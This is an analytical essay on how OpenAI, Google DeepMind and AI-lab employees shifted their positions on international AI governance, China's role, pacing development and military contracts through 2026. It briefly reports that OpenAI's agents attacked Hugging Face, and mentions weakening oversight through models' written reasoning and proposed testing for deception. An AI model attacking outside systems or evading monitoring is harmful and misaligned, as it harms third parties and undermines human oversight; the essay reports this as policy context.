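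Nine days after that plan appeared, Altman proposed an international forum to leaders at the G7 summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Lehane describing it afterwards as a space for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards. He hoped the standards would help countries keep their access to the most capable models, which was a pressing concern after that month's restrictions on Anthropic. His description left out China, which had been a possible member in May.

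Altman published his own version in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He also wanted the forum to govern AI companies and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely.

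Later that month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Altman began to talk about slowing down. He called the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved, Semafor reported. OpenAI also backed a petition by AI workers calling for ways to pace AI development. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also talked with the White House about tools for pacing development that the government could use later if needed, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

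### September 2026

OpenAI returned to most of its earlier positions within about three weeks. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and promised to advocate international standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote mainly for American legislators and did not mention China. He presented strong safeguards as part of what the United States needed for "lasting American leadership".

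Altman then gave China its most prominent role yet. In an interview on 11 September, he said that Trump and Xi would share the Nobel Peace Prize if they agreed on standards and testing (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). He thought the agreement could fit on one page. It would set requirements that developers had to meet before going further, and either the two countries or an international body would oversee it. They would also ensure that neither country got so far ahead in the technology that it became too powerful.

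That fits awkwardly with what Lehane had written two days before, because a pact that stops either country from pulling far ahead would also stop the United States. Lehane's aim is compatible with such a pact if "leadership" means staying modestly ahead or writing the standards that others adopt, but not if it means the growing lead that some in Washington have in mind. Neither man said which of these OpenAI meant, and a Chinese negotiator would want to know.

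A smaller mismatch concerns recursive self-improvement. Lehane wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it was safe. Pachocki had just written that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. The two statements are probably compatible, since OpenAI plans to keep people involved, but that depends heavily on the word "fully".

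On 12 September, Altman responded to Amodei's essay with a post agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to match Anthropic's offer on embedded evaluators (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The post does not mention China. Altman had already told Fortune that the industry should put competition aside to deal with safety risks, and had hinted at a pact among the companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

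OpenAI made a formal proposal on 21 September, just after the first session of talks between the two governments. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes a section headed "The United States should lead". *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted safety institutes around the world to help set standards through CAISI, with shared measures for classifying and reporting incidents. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) summarised the proposal as a request for an American-led coalition. The next day, Sasha Baker, who runs OpenAI's national security policy, said she was "cautiously optimistic" about working with China, according to *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026).

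At the Security Council on the 23rd, Altman did not mention American leadership in the passages that reporters quoted. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else". He wanted standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also denied that OpenAI was locked in a race in which it could not slow down. That statement would probably have been out of place in the *Economic Blueprint*. ABC News added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models since calling for pacing.

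By early October, the debate had returned to American regulation. As the industry signed up to Trump's voluntary safety accord, Altman said the world would have to accept some of the "bad things" people do with AI, though not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*).

### Founder, member or admitted user

OpenAI has at different times proposed, or at least left room for, three roles for China in an international AI body. As a *founder*, China would help write the rules. As a *member*, it would join a body that others designed but have a say in later decisions. As an *admitted user*, it would get access to the technology in return for following the rules, and might have no say at all.

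| Proposal | Who would be in charge | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, post on superintelligence | An international authority | Unnamed; a possible founder, inspected like everyone else |
| July 2024, op-ed | A coalition led by the United States | Outside the coalition, but a partner in dialogue |
| March 2025, White House submission | The United States and its closest partners | Excluded |
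| May 2026, Lehane to reporters | The United States | Possible member |
| June 2026, Lehane after the G7 | Democratic countries | Absent |
| July 2026, op-ed | The United States | Unnamed; an admitted user, perhaps a member |
| 11 September 2026, Altman interview | Both countries, or an international body | Founder |
| 21 September 2026, standards proposal | The United States, through CAISI | Depends on which institutes take part |

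OpenAI called for global cooperation in 2023, dropped the idea, and returned to it in 2026, but most of the 2026 proposals differ from the 2023 post in who would be in charge. The 2023 post proposed an authority over every advanced project, including American ones. In most of the later versions, the United States leads and China can join or follow. Only the Fortune interview treats the two countries as equals. That was a spoken answer to a journalist's question, and OpenAI's written proposal ten days later had a section on why America should lead.

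How much this matters depends on what leading involves. If the United States chaired the meetings while China had a vote on the standards, the Chinese government might find that acceptable. The July proposal could give the leader much more power. A forum that supplies technology to countries that follow the rules can also withhold it from countries that don't, and could end up having the same effect as export controls. Altman's forum would then resemble the coalition that Amodei had proposed in June, although Altman's invitation to join was more welcoming.

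Doing the work through safety institutes has a similar drawback. China was not in the international network of these institutes that governments formed in November 2024. Someone would have to invite China to join, and the Trump administration might not.

OpenAI often compares its proposed international AI agency to the IAEA, but the comparison leaves unclear how China would take part. China joined the IAEA only in 1984, 27 years after its creation. China and the United States are also among the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which do not have to accept the inspections that other members do. An AI agency on that model might exempt the two countries whose AI projects matter most. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was stricter, since it covered any project above a certain threshold. It is unclear from Lehane's remarks in May 2026 whether he had this stricter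 version in mind.

### Why the position moved

**New beliefs about risk.** If OpenAI came to think AI more dangerous, it should have called for cooperation more strongly after alarming evidence, including to audiences that did not want to hear it. It should also have begun to make some sacrifices. Much of what OpenAI did and said in the summer and autumn of 2026 fits this explanation. It stopped training a model after the July attack, and Altman called for international standards at the UN a day after Trump had rejected global regulation there. Pachocki gave technical reasons for alarm, including that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Companies seldom admit to changing their minds, but Lehane wrote that OpenAI now supported some state bills it had not endorsed before, after reconsidering them "in light of the recent jump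 in capabilities".

But that admission was about California, and he withdrew nothing that OpenAI had said about China. The July attack also can't explain why Altman brought back the IAEA in February or why Lehane invited China in May, because both came before it. Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April may have influenced Lehane, since it had already unsettled the White House. A growing belief in the risk explains the earlier years even less well. Pachocki recalls that he and a colleague spent a night at the office in mid-2023, trying to absorb research results that convinced them they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. Yet over the next two years, OpenAI's public message moved away from international control. The prospect of such machines may have made winning seem more urgent, but in that case a belief in greater risk could explain a move in either direction.

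Chinese competitors' progress does not fully explain when OpenAI talks more about winning. DeepSeek features prominently in the March 2025 submission, but Altman wrote his op-ed six months before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and the *Economic Blueprint* came out a week before DeepSeek released R1, the model that caused the alarm. In February 2026, Altman was again impressed by Chinese companies, calling their progress "remarkable" according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026). Their progress would predict more talk of racing, but he revived the IAEA idea that same week.

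Chinese progress probably affected OpenAI's arguments more than the direction of its position. One could argue that a close rival makes cooperation more necessary, because slowing down alone would achieve little. That argument fits OpenAI's position in 2026 but not in 2025.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI adapts its message to whoever holds power. If so, the message should change around elections and echo the new government's priorities. OpenAI's statements in the first half of 2025 fit this very well. It published the *Blueprint* a week before the inauguration and wrote its March submission for an administration that had announced a policy of American dominance in AI. OpenAI also wanted a lot from that administration, including contracts. Altman's July 2024 op-ed fits less well because Biden was still president, although Altman could see that an election was coming.

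OpenAI's message changed in 2026 even though the president had not, but its statements about China mostly came around the time of talks between the two governments. Lehane mentioned China hours before a summit at which American officials already planned to explore a channel for discussing AI. The September standards proposal followed a weekend of talks between Bessent and He Lifeng. OpenAI seems most willing to bring up China when Washington is already talking to China, which is sensible lobbying and also makes the statements less politically risky. Altman's UN speech is the main exception, so it deserves more weight.

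If commercial need drove OpenAI's statements, its business requests should have stayed fairly steady while its reasons for them changed. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres, protect training data and block state laws. By the summer of 2026, its problem was the US government's power over its sales. It had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners, SiliconANGLE noted, and it had just seen Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. A forum that guaranteed access for countries that followed the rules would have been very useful to OpenAI. This explanation fits the June and July proposals best.

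It explains much less about why Altman would endorse slowing down, or why Lehane would support state laws that OpenAI had asked the White House to override. Lehane wanted the frontier safety rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced developers, including OpenAI, so his support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller rivals, which is sometimes why large companies welcome rules.

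No single explanation covers all three years. OpenAI turned towards racing in 2025 mainly because of the new administration and what the company wanted from it. The call for pacing in the summer and autumn of 2026 probably reflects real alarm, since it came with a halted training run and a disagreement with the president. China's place in the proposals has changed more with the diplomatic calendar and the audience than with any stated belief about risk.

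OpenAI has changed its position twice in three years without saying what would make it change again, so even a sincere statement from September 2026 gives a Chinese official little indication of what the company will want in 2028. OpenAI could reduce this doubt with little effort by sending the White House a second submission that replaced the three tiers it submitted in March 2025 with the one-page pact Altman described to Fortune. That would withdraw its earlier claim in writing to the same audience.

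## Who speaks for Google: DeepMind's proposals and the parent company's defence work

OpenAI's position changed over three years, but the same few executives stated it throughout. At Google, different people have said different things within weeks of each other, so an outsider has to decide whose statements count as the company's. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, wants international institutions to govern AI. Google's policy staff have told the White House that officials worry too much about AI's risks, and Google has licensed its models to the American military.

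### Finding the official voice

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country to a treaty without written authority, which most other people need. Companies publish no similar list of who can speak for them on AI policy. A company's *official voice* on a question is the person or office whose statements the company then acts on, and it may differ from one question to another.

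Several people and departments could claim to speak for Google. The head of DeepMind knows the most about what the models can do. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The policy office writes to governments, and the sales division negotiates with the agencies that buy Google's products.

When Hassabis and Pichai disagree, it helps to ask who can commit money, who signs contracts and who can be overruled. A promise to slow down means little from someone who doesn't control the computing budget, and contracts bind the company whatever its scientists think. Pichai has more authority than Hassabis on all three counts. But authority is all these questions test, and a laboratory head could be a poor guide to Google's sales and still be the best guide to what its researchers fear.

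### A CERN and an IAEA for AI

Hassabis's most ambitious idea, described in interviews, is for countries to work together on the last stages of research towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain). They would do this in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A second institution, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would watch for dangerous projects elsewhere.

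Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, largely because none of them could afford a leading particle accelerator alone. Its members pay according to their national income, and physicists from around the world use its machines. In an AI version, countries would pool researchers and computing power, and scientists would set the pace of the riskiest steps without a competitor a few months behind. This would suit Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a slightly slower pace, but that it would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

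CERN never had to recruit its scientists from a profitable industry, because no companies were selling the results of particle physics research. AI companies already own the equipment and make money from it, so an AI laboratory modelled on CERN would have to take over much of their work or compete with them. Google would have to contribute more than almost anyone, and Hassabis has no authority to offer its chips.

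CERN's founding convention also bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. If an international AI laboratory published everything about an advanced system, that could help criminals or a hostile army, but if it kept its results secret, countries outside it would have little reason to trust it. Geopolitics has also affected CERN, which let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

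The IAEA promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with each country's records. They use a measure called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If they find cheating, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't stop anyone itself.

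An AI inspectorate could count chips and check large data centres for training runs above some limit. It would struggle to find an equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium used in nuclear inspection, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so any limit soon goes out of date. A finished model is also far easier to copy than plutonium. Nuclear inspection depends on distinguishing civil from military use, which is much harder when the same model can summarise a patient's notes and a drone's footage. Google now sells Gemini, its main family of models, to both civil and military customers.

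### What Hassabis has asked for since 2025

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he thought the world was getting worse at reaching such agreement and gave climate policy as an example. Four months later, at a festival in London, he said there had to be "some form of international cooperation" because AI crosses every border, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). In an interview published by Fortune (2026) in April, he spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that building AGI safely mattered much more than the commercial race. He named the Chinese laboratories among those who would decide how AGI development went, and wanted more international coordination on safety.

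Hassabis has been more consistent than OpenAI, since he told each of these audiences much the same thing over more than a year. But each time he also said that geopolitics made cooperation very hard. He is surely right, but this belief is also convenient for a Google executive because it means Google doesn't have to act yet.

By the summer, Hassabis's remarks had become more urgent. In June he told an audience that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted "smart regulation", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In July he made a detailed proposal for an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, broker-funded organisation that polices brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and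 Exchange Commission.

At first, developers would volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for hacking skill, the ability to help with biological weapons, and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

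FINRA has power over brokers because the law makes nearly all of them join, and the AI body would lack that power while it remained voluntary. A larger gap is that models would be tested only before release, so a company could build a very capable model, keep it in-house and use it to develop the next one without submitting it to anyone. Oddly, Hassabis's scheme doesn't clearly cover self-improving systems, which he lists among the dangers ahead.

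China's place in this plan is much smaller than it would be in a CERN for AI. Hassabis writes of a "geopolitical race" without naming China. The rules could apply to models from any country, so a Chinese developer might have to pass American tests to sell in America. China's role here is closest to that of admitted user, one of the roles OpenAI's proposals offered it, though Hassabis hopes that other countries will later agree on shared standards. The board would mostly consist of independent experts, with seats for industry, government and supporters of open models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, and may have concluded that a small American body was achievable but a large international one was not.

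Hassabis published the essay on his own Substack page but signed it with his job title, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto". It was not yet clear whether he was speaking for his company when Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) presented him the next day as someone who could speak for all the AI companies.

### The handover in August

Three weeks later Hassabis stopped running DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and told staff he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai but does not have the title of chief executive, according to Fortune (2026).

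Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reported that Hassabis was using his new freedom to press for independent oversight. If he gave up control of a leading AI laboratory for that purpose, the sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe. But Google's newest model was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors, so he or Pichai may have had other reasons for the change.

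Whatever the reason, Hassabis now has less power to do what he recommends. In the same announcements, Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory must operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Their remarks matter because they set the schedule, even though memos to staff during a difficult reorganisation are bound to sound energetic.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, and Parekh reported that Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk had all publicly agreed by that night. Altman and Musk run their companies, but Hassabis had stopped running even his laboratory more than five weeks earlier, and his agreement did not commit Google to anything unless Pichai shared it.

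### The end of the weapons pledge

DeepMind once had unusually strong promises about military work. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned in June 2026, lists them in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an account of his last months there. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he writes, the agreement barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 the laboratory, Hassabis and other senior staff signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's own AI principles, published the same year, ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

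Google dropped those exclusions on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the old principles with the new ones to see what Google had removed.

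In place of the exclusions, Google would judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. It would also consider whether the work needed specially commissioned research or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". Under the second criterion, Google could decline to design a targeting system but still sell the army a general-purpose model that someone else might build into one.

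Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that Hassabis can't say this after announcing the changes himself. Read charitably, Hassabis meant the method of weighing benefits against risks, which was already in the 2018 principles. But the 2018 principles also prohibited some work regardless of that balance, and the revised ones contain no such prohibitions. Google (2026) itself says in its yearly report on responsible AI that it updated the principles to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

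Hassabis's signature on the February post makes it hard to see DeepMind as a peaceful laboratory at odds with its parent company, or to believe everything he says about cooperation while blaming others for the defence contracts. He may have lost an internal argument and signed out of loyalty, but he went on to defend the change, which a reluctant signatory need not have done.

The post also appeared about a week before Hassabis said in Paris that most nations needed to agree on AI rules. The two statements are consistent if he wants every country to agree on safety rules while democracies build the most powerful systems. That is close to Amodei's position, though Amodei has at least explained how he thinks the two goals connect.

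A month later, in March 2025, Google's policy office advised the White House on its AI action plan, the same exercise for which OpenAI wrote its three-tier proposal. Google argued that policymakers had for too long focused disproportionately on AI's risks and had often ignored how bad regulation could harm innovation and national competitiveness. It asked for federal rules in place of a patchwork of state laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. It supported export controls in principle but complained that the Biden administration's version put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. Like Microsoft's, Google's message about American leadership was largely about being able to sell abroad.

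Hassabis had just told Axios that the need for rules was growing as AGI came closer. An official in Washington who received the submission and read the interview could easily have told that the submission was Google's request, because it was addressed to the government and asked for specific things.

### Protest at Google, from Project Maven to Gemini

Google's employees have also tried to influence the company's position on defence work, with declining success. In 2018 they discovered that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned. Management resisted at first, but then decided not to renew the contract, and Google published its AI principles soon after.

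Google's managers seem to have learned from the employee revolt over Maven how to prevent another. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In April 2024, when employees held sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired dozens of them.

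The largest recent dispute began early in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page alternative with contract wording and ways to oversee how the military used Gemini. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes that junior staff reviewed it but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later Google signed an agreement allowing "any lawful" use on classified networks, which Turner learned about from a Signal group.

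Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal before it went through, and the total later reached about a thousand. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Management replied in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that management never explicitly acknowledged the agreement in the memo, and that some colleagues still hadn't heard of it. René Mayrhofer, a director who resigned in June, similarly wrote that nobody was debating or communicating the matter inside the company, Business Today (2026) reported.

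There are fewer signatures than in 2018, but the two counts are hard to compare because part of the workforce didn't know there was anything to sign. Layoffs have since left engineers with less bargaining power. Google could also now point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

The protest hurt Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly gave the deal as their reason for resigning, and that some people at the company blamed low morale for part of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google kept the contract anyway, which, by the reasoning about costly signals, makes its willingness to work with the military quite believable. Keeping the contract is weaker evidence that Google's leaders are enthusiastic, because after what happened to Anthropic, even a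 company that disliked the work had a strong reason to sign.

Turner draws a harsher lesson about Hassabis, who told his biographer that he first wanted safety guarantees that would not depend on trust, then decided to focus on building "real trust" and having a seat at the table. Turner asks what Hassabis has achieved with that seat, since the contract contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But the 2014 agreement shows the weakness of his approach, because the founders who had obtained Google's promise became Google employees and had to rely on persuasion if the company changed its mind.

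### Which voice predicts what

In the spring of 2025, the February post was a better guide to Google's military work over the next eighteen months than the 2014 agreement or the 2018 pledge. The post described the kind of sale that Google made fourteen months later, while the two earlier commitments would have badly misled a forecaster. Hassabis wrote both kinds of statement, so the useful distinction is between what he says on Google's behalf, on its website and alongside another executive, and what he says for himself.

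Pichai's and Kavukcuoglu's statements deserve the most weight on the pace of development. Nothing in the accounts of Gemini 3.5 Pro's late arrival suggests that Google slowed down on purpose, though the delay could look like restraint to someone who had just heard Hassabis endorse pacing.

It is less clear who speaks for Google on regulation. The policy office's submission suggested that the company would resist compulsory testing, but Hassabis now proposes it. He may turn out to be the better guide to Google's position. He called the government's June freeze on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". A company with many products to launch might well prefer a predictable test to a sudden order, so Google's commercial interest may be moving towards his view. Its position would be clearer if its lobbyists asked Congress for the standards body.

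Hassabis is most useful as a source on what Google's scientists believe about the danger. He has access to results that outsiders lack, and colleagues with similar access share his concern. DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's vice president for AI safety signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

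A Chinese official would probably care most about whether Google would accept limits that also bound its Chinese competitors. To use invented figures, suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that Hassabis sincerely wants such limits, and that the chance of Google accepting them is 25% if Hassabis is sincere and 10% if he isn't. The overall chance that Google would accept them is then 19%. If a long private conversation left the official certain that Hassabis was sincere, that figure would rise only to 25%. He would learn far more if Pichai endorsed pacing under his own name and then repeated the endorsement to Alphabet's shareholders.

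## Employees' statements and their employers' lobbying

Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but Google did not answer a request for comment on it the next day. Anthropic's chief executive also signed the text, and the company then endorsed it.

A *personal signature* records what one employee believes. It is useful because the employee may have seen unreleased models and internal test results, but employees usually can't make their employer act on their opinions. An *executive signature* comes from someone who can, such as a chief executive, although executives may say they signed as private citizens. In a *corporate endorsement*, the company itself supports the statement. Outsiders can then challenge lobbying that contradicts it, for instance by asking why the company wanted tools for slowing AI in July but opposed a bill to create them in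 October.

A signature is also stronger evidence of personal conviction when it is awkward to give. Anthropic engineers who signed a statement that their chief executive had signed risked very little, and may even have felt some pressure to sign. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed on the day his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, published a newspaper article attacking talk of AI doom. Zhao's signature is therefore better evidence of conviction than most of those from Anthropic, though it is weaker evidence of what his company will do.

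### What the July statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It argues that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools, both technical and political, that it would take to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

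The employees' statement asks for preparations for a slowdown rather than an immediate one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it.

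The statement doesn't list the tools either. Some would presumably be technical, such as ways to measure how much AI research AI systems are doing, and others legal. Two signatories, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which limits the agreements competitors can make. This is one reason for employees to petition Washington even though their employers could, in theory, talk to each other directly.

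The statement also doesn't specify whether the "international" effort should include China, and the signatories' views and priorities differed. In comments on a copy of the list posted on GitHub, Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown it wanted to collaborate and that the United States should work with it. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought a deal could start with just the United States and China.

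Ball, one of the signatories, had helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Another signatory, Ben Buchanan, now a consultant to Anthropic, advised the Biden White House when it was restricting China's access to chips. A Chinese official who read the list would recognise people he associates with the effort to hold China back. He might take their signatures as proof that the statement is insincere or as a sign that even hawks have become worried, and he could not tell from the text alone which is right.

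### Who signed

The list had 1,134 names and anonymous entries on its first day, 28 July, and soon reached 1,171. By 2 August it stood at 1,324, according to Willison (2026). On the first day, 867 people, or 76%, signed by name. The other 267 withheld their names from the public, but not from the organisers, who checked everyone's employment through a company email address or other proof, such as a photograph of a staff badge. (One OpenAI employee appears only as "Roon", his name on social media. He said he had signed with his real name and the organisers thought the other was cooler.)

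Of the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies. Besides Amodei, Anthropic's signatories included co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's most senior signatories were Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer.

The share of each workforce that signed is harder to establish. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a calculation based on LinkedIn headcounts, which gives 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at nearly a quarter, which would require a workforce less than half the size of its LinkedIn headcount. Anthropic's share is much the highest by either method. Employees who did not sign weren't necessarily opposed, since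 these figures come from the first day and many people may not have seen the statement. Not all the signatories were researchers; they included a recruiter at Anthropic and an account executive who handles its public-sector customers.

Signatories also disagreed about pacing itself, as The Decoder pointed out. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The list names 867 employees, which would be difficult for a public relations department to fake, and it shows that many people at competing companies expect automated research to speed up AI and think nobody is ready for it.

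### Earlier letters

Letters about AI risk have tended to attract fewer signatures from people at the leading companies when the letters made greater demands. In March 2023, an open letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

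Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of three leading companies, all signed it. The statement did not oblige them to do anything, so they could continue training models.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a set of *red lines*, meaning AI behaviours or uses that all parties forbid, and on ways to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The chief executives of the three companies did not sign. The deadline is now a few weeks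 away, and the closest thing the United States and China have to a red line is their spoken understanding about military decisions.

A month after the Red Lines call, the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, but included very few current employees of frontier developers. One was Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed the July statement.

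None of these texts mentions China, but a demand addressed to all governments, or to everyone, includes it by implication. Chinese scientists could also sign some of them. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed the extinction statement. *Pacing the Frontier* is narrower. In it, people who mostly work for four American companies ask the American government for help, and they offer the Chinese government nothing directly.

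The statement breaks the pattern because it makes a concrete request and more than a thousand employees still signed it. Mowshowitz attributes this to the drafting. The organisers separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, replaced "pause" with "pace", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought this played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start by praising the commute it might make possible.

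Mowshowitz is probably right that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. But if the wording is mild enough for doubtful employees to sign, a company can also endorse it without changing what it tells Congress.

### What the companies tell Washington

American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on, but not what their lobbyists say. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, and Anthropic's spending was more than four times its 2024 total. These figures measure how much a company wants to be heard, but they don't show its position, because two companies can spend the same amount on opposite sides of the same bill.

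Advertisements and written submissions are more informative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many of them and argues that technology companies have used competition with China to justify almost everything they wanted. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," as Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, described Washington's open secret. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but it criticises Amodei's version of the race as well.)

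In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China over 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

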